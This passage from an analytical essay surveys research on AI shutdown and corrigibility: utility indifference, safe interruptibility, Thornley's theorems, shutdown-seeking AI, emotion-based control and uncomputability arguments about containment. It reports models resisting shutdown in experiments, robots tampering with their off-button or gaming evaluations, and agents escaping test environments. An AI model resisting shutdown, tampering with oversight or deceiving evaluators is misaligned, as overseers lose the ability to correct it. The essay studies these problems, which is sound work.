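Soares and colleagues wanted a robot that would accept correction even if its goals were wrong, and they called such an agent *corrigible*. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

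If a robot is penalised for bad behaviour but still gains from misleading its owner, it will look for ways of doing so that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare such penalties to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. They wanted to remove the incentive to mislead, and started with the narrower *shutdown problem* of finding a utility function under which the robot shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, builds other machines only if they obey the button too, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

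A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. One proof shows that if the reward is too low, the robot will make sacrifices to stop people pressing the button, and if it is too high, the robot will make sacrifices to get them to press it. As an invented example, suppose that staying on is worth 30 to the robot and there is a 50% chance that people will press the button. The robot can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but tampering reduces the value of staying on to 29. It leaves the button alone only if the reward for shutting down is between 27.75 and 30.25. The range is narrower if tampering requires a smaller sacrifice, and it moves whenever the robot's prospects change.

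Their candidate solution was *utility indifference*, which comes from Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, pictures an AI with explosives attached and a person ready to detonate them if it turns on humanity. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator, unless it was somehow indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the robot's utility is

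- U_N, its normal utility, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f, its utility for shutting down plus a compensation, if somebody does.

The compensation f is the normal utility the robot expects if nobody presses the button, minus the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. If it expects 30 from staying on and 5 from shutting down, f is 25, and adding f to the shutdown utility makes it expect 30 either way. If a fear of being off lowers its shutdown utility from 5 to −15, f rises to 45 and cancels the fear. This works only for a fear that appears in the utility function, not for one that narrows the robot's attention or makes it slow to notice the command.

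Soares and colleagues prove that this robot shuts down when it sees the button pressed and won't give up anything just to make a press more or less likely. Before it sees a press, it behaves like a robot with the normal goal that believes nobody will ever press the button. This behavior causes two failures.

The first involves other machines. Suppose the robot is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machinery obey the shutdown button, but it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to do so, because it plans as if nobody will press the button. The second is that the robot can gain by "managing the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin without interfering is worth 5 on average. If the robot builds an arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed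 only when the coin lands heads. The compensation for being shut down is based on what happens when nobody presses the button, so the robot expects 10 however the coin lands.

Soares and colleagues thought that calculating the compensation differently might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the machinery, because a robot that is fully compensated for being shut down has no reason to care whether shutdown works. Armstrong's own version avoids that failure, but they reported that it still makes the robot act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. They concluded that nobody had solved the shutdown problem, and that even defining "shut down" is hard for a robot in the middle of a building project. The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale for the household robot with its pan of hot oil.

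### Learning not to mind interruptions

Utility indifference applies to a robot that plans with a known utility function. A robot that learns from experience poses a different problem, because each interruption may teach it to avoid the next one. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person switches the robot off outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. These interruptions lower the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, which unintentionally teaches the robot to stay indoors.

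Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the robot's behaviour rather than as an event in its surroundings. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, after repeated interruptions, it still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether an agent passes depends on how it learns. *Q-learning*, a standard method, scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next. When someone stops the robot in the rain, the best next action is still "carry the box in", so going outside keeps its high score. *Sarsa*, a similar method, uses the value of the action actually taken next. Here that is "stop", so the score for going outside falls. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, and that a small change to Sarsa fixes it. By the same logic, even a penalty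 for being off wouldn't teach a Q-learning robot to avoid places where people switch it off, because the penalty lowers only the score for the forced stop.

The proofs for these methods require a finite world in which the robot can get from any situation to any other and never stops trying every action. A kitchen fails the first of these requirements on the robot, because a broken plate can't be restored. Orseau and Armstrong partly answer this objection with a proof for an idealised agent that learns to do well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown, though no computer could run it.

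Their guarantee also allows the button to fail some of the time during learning. If people always interrupt an agent in the same situation, it may never find out what would have happened next, so the agent in the proofs can ignore some presses and only gradually obeys more of them. On the schedule they proved sufficient, the idealised agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. They left open whether a faster schedule would work.

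They also left open whether their approach extends to *policy search*, in which training adjusts behaviour directly instead of scoring actions. Developers now mostly use policy search methods when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The approach also doesn't cover planned interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, because a robot that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it won't put the plates down beforehand.

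### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

Soares and colleagues' results apply to agents that maximise expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how much of the difficulty remains under weaker assumptions. He imagines an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. He first assumes that tampering uses no resources and changes only the chance of a press.

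He proves that if such an agent even slightly prefers what it expects from staying on, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. If it prefers being off, it will reliably try to get the button pressed. The proof needs six conditions. The agent's preferences must be transitive and must not depend on what other options are available. It must look at least one step ahead, prefer a better chance of a better outcome, and be indifferent to shifts in probability between outcomes it likes equally. It must also not care about tampering with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

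An agent might avoid tampering if it had no preference about being on or off, but Thornley shows that this is hard to arrange. Consider an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer. Its run can be short or long, and it can discover zero to five facts in either, which makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three. It must then prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with three. Thornley proves that it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, so in at least 30 it has a reason to tamper, either to cause shutdown or to prevent it.

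An agent usually has to give something up to tamper with its shutdown button, such as time it could have spent on its task. Thornley's third theorem shows that this isn't a reliable safeguard. An agent that is ever willing to give up something now for more later will in some cases also give up something now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Robots need patience for almost any useful task.

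Engineers could instead train the agent to dislike tampering, which would break the last of the six conditions. Thornley replies that "tampering" is a complicated concept and that engineers can't yet predict or explain how trained systems behave. They would struggle to be sure the dislike was broad and strong enough to hold in every likely situation.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is less worried. When his dog picks something up on a walk, it would rather eat it but drops it when he asks. He separates what the dog prefers in general from what it prefers once somebody has made a request, and argues that Thornley's theorem concerns general preferences. A robot could likewise prefer to keep washing up and still prefer to stop once its owner has asked. That seems to me a good description of an obedient robot, but it doesn't remove the difficulty with tampering, because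 a robot that stops when asked might still learn to avoid hearing the request.

Thornley proposes giving up *completeness*, the condition that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or likes them exactly equally. People often violate it. Someone may have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none if the law firm offers an extra $100 a year. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would have made her prefer law. An agent could prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length but have gaps between short runs and long ones. The prospect of one more fact in a long run then wouldn't give the agent a reason to guard the button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines gaps like these with the off-switch game's uncertainty about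 what people want, in a model where the robot can block or cause its own shutdown instruction.

Gaps in an agent's preferences can lead it to make foolish trades. It might swap a short run with five facts for a long run with three, because it has no preference between them, and then swap that for a short run with four. It would end up with one fact fewer and nothing in return. A rule against choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down would prevent this, but the agent would have to keep track of its past options.

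Thorstad objects more broadly that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making systems perform worse. He thinks whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how common resistance to shutdown really is. Robots with emotions present a more basic obstacle as well, because a fear of being off is itself a preference for long runs over short ones. Training would have to remove the fear, or at least its influence on choice, for the gaps to exist.

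### Robots that want to be off

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. It resembles the robot in the worked example with an aversion below −50. If the AI could reach its own switch, it would turn itself off and be useless, so designers put obstacles in its way and remove them in return for work. In one example, the button is in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. As long as the AI can't hack, it does tasks for people in exchange for access. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, so the goal acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

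Goldstein and Robinson offer arguments, not a proof. They expect shutdown to be easier to define and reward than something like human flourishing. They also note that an AI that has made a thousand paperclips can keep checking its count forever, while an AI that has shut down can't do anything more. This would spare people the unlimited precautions that a robot might take to protect its battery.

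Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that an AI that badly wants to be off but can't reach its button may do something harmful so that people press it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can make misbehaviour a poor way to get shut down. For instance, they could respond by cutting the AI's computing power until it can no longer cause trouble, without quite turning it off. If the AI still finds a way to misbehave, people shut it down and build a better version.

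This reply works if the first misbehaviour is minor, such as a disturbing picture from an AI whose job is to draw cute animals. It works much less well if the quickest way for a robot to get switched off is to set fire to the kitchen, because the harm comes before anyone can learn from it. Goldstein and Robinson accept that building the right obstacles for a superintelligent AI may be impossible. They also acknowledge that their AI, though easy to switch off, might resist attempts to change its goal, and that it might try to destroy far more than one machine if it came to regard every copy of itself as part of itself.

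### From the models to trained systems

Newer proofs avoid some of these problems. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), by Nayebi, adapts Garber and colleagues' game with private information and proves that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee corrigibility in the adapted game. The utilities are strictly ranked, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh obeying the switch, and the robot doesn't have to be uncertain about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) criticises the off-switch game for assuming an agent that already tries to serve people, which is itself an unsolved problem. It describes a way to convert any goal into one under which an agent accepts shutdown. The converted goal meets all of Soares and colleagues' requirements except the one about building obedient machines, which an extension addresses.

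All these results assume an agent with certain preferences and derive what it would do. They don't show that training would produce those preferences. An engineer can write f into an equation, but when training a robot she can only reward behaviour and hope that the right motives develop. The proofs also don't establish how large c is in any actual machine, or whether it changes when the machine is under strain.

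The same gap weakens the arguments that machines will resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that staying on is the better choice under most goals an agent could be given. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that how an agent would behave under most reshufflings of its values reveals little about how it will behave with the values it has. Developers don't pick a robot's goals at random. Thorstad similarly argues that an agent may also value human welfare, and could then prefer shutdown to causing a catastrophe. According to *The Veto Variable*, no result currently decides between Paul Christiano's view that training tends to correct a slightly disobedient system towards corrigibility and the worry that training could produce systems that hide and protect their goals.

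Experiments on real models therefore matter, although so far they are narrow. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would lead to their shutdown. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions put shutdown above everything else. All three models now have successors.

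The models had originally been instructed to finish a task, so they may simply have misjudged which instruction took priority. Thorstad cites a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind that supports this reading. When they explained to three leading models how to comply with the shutdown, the resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they said the reason for the shutdown was to wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had been strongly averse to being off, that explanation should have increased their resistance.

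## Guilt, empathy and care as means of control

Fear of being switched off makes a robot harder to stop, but other emotions might make it safer. A robot with something like guilt might hold back after doing harm, and one that cared about people might not want to harm them at all. Researchers' proposals for installing such emotions vary widely in detail. One is an algorithm that has run in simulation, while the best known is an analogy with motherhood.

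### A guilt counter for an armed robot

Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam, roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the algorithm with US Army funding and presented it in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) explains how it would work in an armed drone. A component called the ethical governor first checks every proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war. In one simulation it blocks a strike on enemy soldiers at a funeral, because the rules protect the cemetery as a cultural site. If an attack goes wrong anyway, the ethical adaptor adds to a running total called guilt and takes weapons away as the total rises.

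Guilt rises when an operator criticises the robot, or when the robot checks the results of an attack and finds more damage than it predicted. The amount added is

guilt = a × (β − θ).

Here β is the sum of the harm done, weighted by kind, plus a term for the operator's input. Designers or commanders set the threshold θ for each robot before the mission. The scaling factor a lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for more important missions.

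In the simulation that Arkin and colleagues describe, an unmanned helicopter carries guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. Ground forces then report that two civilians died, and the helicopter detects serious damage to a nearby building.

| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | infinite | 0 | 0 |
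| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target justified | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Building damage beyond what the target justified | 25 | 1 | 25 |

The last two amounts measure how badly the robot misjudged the harm, so two deaths count as 1 in the third row. The contributions total 77. The mission has medium importance, so a is 0.75, and guilt rises by 57.75 if θ and the operator's term are left out. That is above the threshold for bombs, the most destructive weapons on board, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again kills more civilians than it predicted. Its guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon until an operator overrides it or people review the mission. The helicopter can still fly reconnaissance.

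The simulation shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how many lives it would save, because Arkin and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily, as a proof of concept. Some of the design choices are worrying whatever the numbers. The same bombing would add 77 to the robot's guilt on a mission of low importance but only 38.5 on one of high importance, so guilt restrains the robot least when its commanders most want the target destroyed. The robot's self-check also responds more to surprise than to harm, so it adds no guilt if an attack kills exactly as many civilians as the robot predicted. Without the report from the ground forces, the damaged building alone would have added only 18.75.

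A big advantage of the adaptor as a means of control is that guilt can only reduce what the robot is allowed to do. A household version might lose permission to handle crystal after breaking more than it expected to, then china, then everything, until its owner restored its privileges. Arkin and colleagues say they don't mean that the robot experiences guilt. The robot would behave the same way if an engineer renamed the guilt variable "error count". But a more capable robot that planned ahead to complete its mission might learn to avoid inspecting the damage, because it can't lose its weapons over harm that nobody detects.

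The adaptor also doesn't make the robot better at its job. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defines "machine guilt" as an internal state that prompts a robot to revise its picture of the world so that it doesn't repeat a mistake. The helicopter lost the use of its bombs, but its casualty predictions didn't improve. Arkin and colleagues planned a review stage that could add new prohibitions after each mission, but they had not built it. They also suggested that reinforcement learning might one day set some of the numbers. If the reward were for destroying targets, I'd expect training to push the guilt weights down, because a disarmed robot can't earn that reward.

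Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the US military would use his architecture. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he wrote that he hoped to add compassion, empathy and remorse for robots that look after children or old people. Compassion is harder to build than guilt because psychologists have produced few models of it to copy. He also warned that artificial emotions are designed to encourage people to become attached to machines, and that this can harm those people.

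### Maternal instincts for a superintelligence

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, said at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts". He expects any sufficiently smart AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so he thinks people can't keep such systems submissive by force. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*).

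ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre que cuida de su bebé indefenso?* (2026) reports Geoffrey Hinton's remarks at a science festival in Tenerife. He said a mother is far more capable than her baby, but its crying can determine what she does because her instinct pushes her to respond. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* quotes him as wanting AI systems to "care more about us than they do about themselves".

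A baby can get its mother out of bed but has almost no other control over her. She decides whether it is hungry or tired, and she holds it still for a vaccination while it screams. In Yampolskiy's terms, this is mostly delegated control, with the mother in charge. In Hinton's picture, people would stay in the baby's position, whereas real mothers gradually let their children make their own decisions as they grow up.

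In the 2025 talk, Hinton also made a comparison that seems to me to count against the one with a mother and her baby. He warned that AI might come to manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets, according to Madata's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα»*, a Greek report. The adult with the sweets and the mother are both far cleverer than the child, but the baby is protected because its mother wants it to be well. The mother analogy describes a good outcome, but it doesn't give people a way to control a machine that lacks this motive.

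Futurism's *Mommy Issues* raises another objection: scientists dispute whether women have an innate maternal instinct. Hinton himself mentioned both instinct and social pressure as reasons mothers look after their children. If much of a mother's care comes from learning and from other people's expectations, engineers have no single mechanism to copy, and a superintelligence might not care what others expect of it.

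Not all mothers look after their children, either. Hinton claimed only that "most" caring AI systems would want to keep the instinct, and he expects the caring ones to protect people from the rest. That requires the caring systems to be at least as powerful as the others. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" and conceded in 2025 that it wasn't clear how to build such systems. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), researchers still have no reliable method for doing so.

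### Built-in empathy and submission

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on LinkedIn that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of his own. LeCun's 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, presents the approach of that name as a route to "steerable and safe" systems. He wants to build AI that can act only to achieve objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*, the guardrails would include submission to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

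LeCun would put these instincts in an *intrinsic cost* module, which scores how bad each state of the world is. A *world model* predicts future states, and the agent tries to keep its cost low over the long run. Suppose a household robot can clear the table by a fast route at a cost of 2 or a slow one at a cost of 5. If the fast route would swing a knife past someone's arm and the guardrail adds 1,000 for that, the robot takes the slow route. Designers can hard-wire other drives into the same module. For example, it might assign a low cost when the robot's battery is full, or when the robot perceives joy in nearby humans, which LeCun suggests as a source of empathy.

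The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who works on reproducing human social instincts in brain-like systems, quotes this part of LeCun's design in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He doesn't think LeCun has solved the problem of giving such a machine the right goals.

Empathy is much harder to hard-wire than the rule about knives, because a sensor can measure the distance between a blade and an arm but can't measure joy. The robot would have to learn what joy looks like, so its designers would have to connect a fixed drive to a concept that the robot doesn't have when they first switch it on, and it might learn the wrong concept. If its detector responds to smiles, the robot can satisfy the drive exactly as built by making its owner happy, by pestering her to smile, or by surrounding itself with pictures of smiling people.

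Submission has a similar weakness. The designers would need to specify whose orders count and prevent the robot from avoiding orders or influencing which ones people give.

### Empathy from vulnerability

LeCun's robot would respond to people's joy without necessarily having anything like joy of its own. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Science Robotics* that empathy needs more than this. In their view, existing work on *artificial empathy*, the attempt to give machines a capacity to share or respond to people's feelings, concentrates on recognising emotions and performing suitable reactions. They claim that this work promotes sociopathic behaviour because it leaves out affect, the state of being moved oneself. According to the website of USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, sociopaths feel little or no concern for other people's pain but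 do at least fear consequences for themselves, while AI systems have neither restraint.

Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, who proposed the homeostatic machines discussed earlier, conclude that AI must be artificially vulnerable to be fully empathic. The rough idea is that a robot for which damage is bad can use its own case to understand what damage means for someone else. *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) similarly proposes that a robot's morality should grow out of internal values that come from its own body, and develop as the robot interacts with its surroundings and with other agents.

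Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that vulnerability is necessary for empathy. Even if it is, it isn't sufficient, because everyone is vulnerable and some people are still cruel. Someone can understand another's pain without wanting to relieve it. A bully, for example, also knows from experience what hurts.

Vulnerability may also make a robot harder to switch off. In the earlier copper pan example, the robot had an aversion of size c to being off and counted its owner's interests at full value. If it instead gives her interests a weight w, where w = 1 is full value, waiting for her decision is worth 30w − 0.4c to the robot and scrubbing without asking is worth 10w. It waits if c is below 50w.

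If the robot's empathy, w, is 0.5, an aversion of 30 is enough to make it bypass its owner, but if w is 2, it will wait even with an aversion of 90. More empathy therefore helps, as Christov-Moore and colleagues would hope. But if making the robot vulnerable doubles both its concern for its owner and its aversion to being off, she gains nothing. Engineers would have to show that their method increases empathy by a larger factor than it increases aversion.

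### A Stoic robot

Designers could build a robot that manages whatever emotions it has, instead of choosing which emotions to install. Murray (2017) proposes this in *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents*, following the ancient Stoics, who thought that people can't control events but can control their responses to them. Murray's agent has emotional capabilities and monitors and controls how it represents and simulates emotional states. He stresses that a Stoic machine would not be emotionless. For example, it could remember its mistakes with something like regret and use the memory to choose better next time.

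Murray wants designers to judge an agent by its internal states, because a system might cooperate strategically until people remove its restrictions. He counts corrigibility as a kind of modesty, which is part of the Stoic virtue of temperance. He also thinks agents should rarely maximise a reward without limits on their impact. Developers of language models have since tried to train their systems to be calm, which is a similar idea.

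A Stoic robot might accept being switched off because its owner's decision is out of its hands. But it could usually influence her decision, and Murray includes a category for things an agent partly controls. His list of virtues also includes moral courage, which he describes as acting for moral reasons despite the consequences. A modest robot would switch off when its owner told it to, while a courageous one might refuse if it thought she was making a serious mistake. The virtues alone, as set out in Murray's position paper, don't settle whether the robot should comply or refuse.

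### When care and obedience conflict

Robots that care about people can also have a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose an elderly woman tells her household robot to switch off at ten every night. It has no fear of being off, so a test for fear would find none, but it estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each night that she will fall on the stairs and need it. If it values being there to help at 10,000, staying on is worth 10 to it each night, entirely for her sake. It might say goodnight, go into the hall and stay on.

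The woman may prefer her privacy to a slightly lower risk of lying on the floor until morning. Many people refuse safety measures that their children want them to accept. A robot that cares about her health but not her right to decide has an incomplete idea of care, so its designers could try to make it value her independence too. The robot would still decide how to weigh her independence against her safety, and she might disagree with its answer.

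LeCun's guardrails of empathy and submission can conflict too. In the copper-pan example, suppose the robot is 90% sure its owner wants a shiny pan, the owner wrongly stops 20% of good actions, and the robot has no aversion to being off. Suppose also that designers add a penalty of 6 for acting without permission, as a simple form of submission.

| Weight on the owner's interests | Value of acting without permission | Value of waiting | What the robot does |
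|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 40 − 6 = 34 | 36 | Waits |
| w = 2 | 80 − 6 = 74 | 72 | Acts |

Doubling the robot's care for its owner makes it disobey her, because its view of her interests competes with her instructions. The same increase would have helped against a fear of being off, where the robot's own interest competed with hers. Hinton wants machines that care more about people than about themselves, which means a w above 1. On its own, that would make this kind of disobedience more likely.

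Designers could avoid a conflict between obedience and care by ranking obedience strictly higher, as Nayebi does in his proofs about corrigible agents. The robot would then use its empathy only to choose between ways of obeying. If told to switch off while holding a hot pan, it would put the pan down gently and then switch off. The robot's obedience would keep people in control, and its care would make it safer and more pleasant to live with.

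According to Zhao (2025), Hinton said that humans would not be the masters of superintelligent AI, and he expected technology leaders to resist the idea of giving it maternal instincts for that reason. The title of TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* therefore misdescribes his half of the proposal, which he doesn't claim would keep humans in control. If his idea worked, people would be safe because the machine wanted them to be, and they might have no way to stop it if it changed its mind.

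The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objects to this. At the same conference, she argued that humans must remain in control from the beginning, according to Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025). ABC 17 News reports that Emmett Shear, who runs the AI alignment company Softmax, suggested building collaborative relationships between people and AI instead of trying to instil human values. Hinton would answer Li that the kind of control she wants won't be available. In August 2026, after AI agents had escaped from their test environments, he told CNN that people wouldn't be able to keep control of such systems just by outthinking them. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) also quotes the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who called the agents "amoral" rather than evil and wanted developers to make them care about people.

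If Hinton is right that control will fail, a caring machine is better than an indifferent one, but if he is wrong, handing decisions to a machine because it cares would give up control unnecessarily. I think this favours installing care as a backup, ranked below obedience, so that it matters mainly if obedience fails. But nobody would find out whether the backup worked until people had already lost control.

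### Whether an installed emotion would last

A backup of this kind has to survive changes to the machine. Hinton thinks a caring AI would keep its maternal instincts even if it could rewrite its own code. According to ABC Color, he argues that a mother may want to sleep while her baby cries, but she wouldn't want to lose the instincts that wake her, because she knows the baby would suffer without them. More generally, an agent deciding whether to change itself judges the change by its current goals. If it cares about people and expects to neglect them once it stops caring, it has a reason to keep caring.

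Guilt and empathy can control a robot only if it cares about people and not merely about relieving an urge. Someone with a fear of flying would happily take a pill to get rid of it. Similarly, a robot that finds crying unpleasant but doesn't care about the person crying could delete the unpleasant feeling. A Stoic robot that can turn down its own fear might also be able to turn down its guilt. Even a robot with real concern for people could lose it by accident, for instance if it rewrote its vision software to run faster and no longer recognised signs of distress.

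A machine doesn't choose the further training its developers give it. Training strengthens whatever leads to reward, whether or not the machine would approve. If a care robot earns more reward by finishing its rounds quickly, training may weaken whatever makes it stop to comfort people. Motherhood is no guide here, because nobody adjusts a mother's brain in this way.

Developers would also have trouble checking whether a robot still had the instinct. Hinton himself warns of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated in emissions tests, in which AI systems that detect an evaluation might change their behaviour to pass it. A robot could then display care during every test even if its drives had changed.

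If a robot's care did resist every change, it would raise the same problem as Soares and colleagues' machine that drugs people to satisfy them. Suppose designers meant to make a robot care about people's wellbeing but made it care about how contented people look. When they tried to correct it, the robot would judge the correction by its present goals and predict that people would look less contented afterwards. By Hinton's own reasoning, it would refuse the correction.

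## Arguments that a more capable system cannot be controlled

Some computer scientists argue that people can't reliably check or direct a machine far more capable than they are. Engineers could look for the motive that makes a robot resist correction and try to change it, but on this view no choice of motives would be enough to keep the robot under control. The arguments include a short mathematical proof and comparisons with tigers and babies.

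### Why nobody can write a perfect harm-checker

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) prove that no program can always determine, correctly and in a finite time, whether running a piece of software will harm anyone. If a household robot can download new software, for example, no program can reliably check every possible download for harm before the robot runs it. A journal published their argument in 2021.

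The proof relies on the *halting problem*, the task of working out from a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this for every program. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that uses it to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

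Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off so that it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful, such as tipping hot oil over the robot's owner.
3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops. It therefore harms someone if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
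4. Give the new program to the checker. If the checker answers "harmful", T stops. If it answers "harmless", T runs forever.
5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for T and I, and it could do the same for any other pair. Since no program can do that, the checker can't exist.

To extend this result from arbitrary software to a single superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program, that its input can include any program, and that it has at least one harmful action available. The machine could then receive the two-step program as part of its input, so no procedure could determine for every input whether the machine would do harm. They define containment as blocking the machine whenever it would harm people and allowing it to act otherwise, and they conclude that nobody can compute how to do this.

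### What the proof leaves open

The second half of that definition matters because the theorem doesn't rule out a checker that blocks every program it can't clear. Such a checker would never let a harmful program through, but it would also block some harmless ones. The owner would then need to know how many useful programs she was losing.

The proof also depends on the program having unlimited time to run. A checker can find out whether a program will take a listed harmful action within its next million steps by simulating those steps. An owner with an off switch doesn't have to predict anything if she can see the robot lift the pan of oil and stop it in time. That fails if the harm happens too fast for her or she doesn't recognise it as harm, but the theorem isn't about either problem.

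A more common reply is that engineers can still build the programs they can check, whatever has been proved about programs in general. Yampolskiy grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. Alfonseca and colleagues also accept that *formal verification* (proving mathematically that a program has some property) works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They deny that it could work for a superintelligence, because such a machine would be written in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think a machine would need these features to help with epidemics or climate change.

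The point about language is weak, because people can use the same languages to write a program that adds two numbers, and that program is easy to check. The part of a robot that thinks also doesn't have to be checkable if a simpler part limits what the robot can do. A fixed circuit could cap the speed of the robot's arm at ten centimetres a second, and an engineer could verify the circuit without knowing anything about the robot's plans.

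The argument about usefulness is stronger. A circuit that prevents the robot from striking a hard blow could not stop it from talking its owner into signing over her savings, because no circuit can measure that. The more a machine's value comes from open-ended advice, the less safety a simple safeguard can guarantee. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks a truly leakproof enclosure for an AI is "impossible, or at least pointless".

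Alfonseca and colleagues give an example that supports both sides of the argument. A *busy beaver* is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general method can identify busy beavers. When they wrote, nobody had classified about 40 programs with only five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case. People can therefore decide every case in a restricted class even when no general method exists. But the best five-state program runs for 47,176,870 steps, while a six-state program found in 2010 runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴, so adding one state can make a program run far too long for anyone to check it by waiting for it to stop.

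The theorem also has little to do with intelligence. It applies to phone apps as much as to a superintelligence, and people use phones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this. They doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence, but they admit that computability theory can't settle the question. The theorem alone therefore gives no reason to think that control gets harder as machines become more capable.

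Developers might also build systems outside a checkable class, even if one exists. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people get to design the machine, so they don't face one that "might as well have arrived from outer space". Yampolskiy agrees in theory but expects otherwise in practice. He says that a leading machine learning conference drew over 10,000 people, while its safety workshop drew at most 100. He infers that safety-minded researchers have about a 1% chance of building the first general AI, or about 9% if each of them is ten times as productive as other researchers. The higher figure would still leave a 91% chance of facing an arbitrary machine.

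Conference attendance is poor evidence for this, and even a team that neglects safety doesn't pick its programs at random. But developers train a language model's behaviour instead of writing it line by line, which supports part of his conclusion. Russell's reply works best for machines that people design in detail, and the most capable systems aren't designed that way.

### Yampolskiy's case for impossibility

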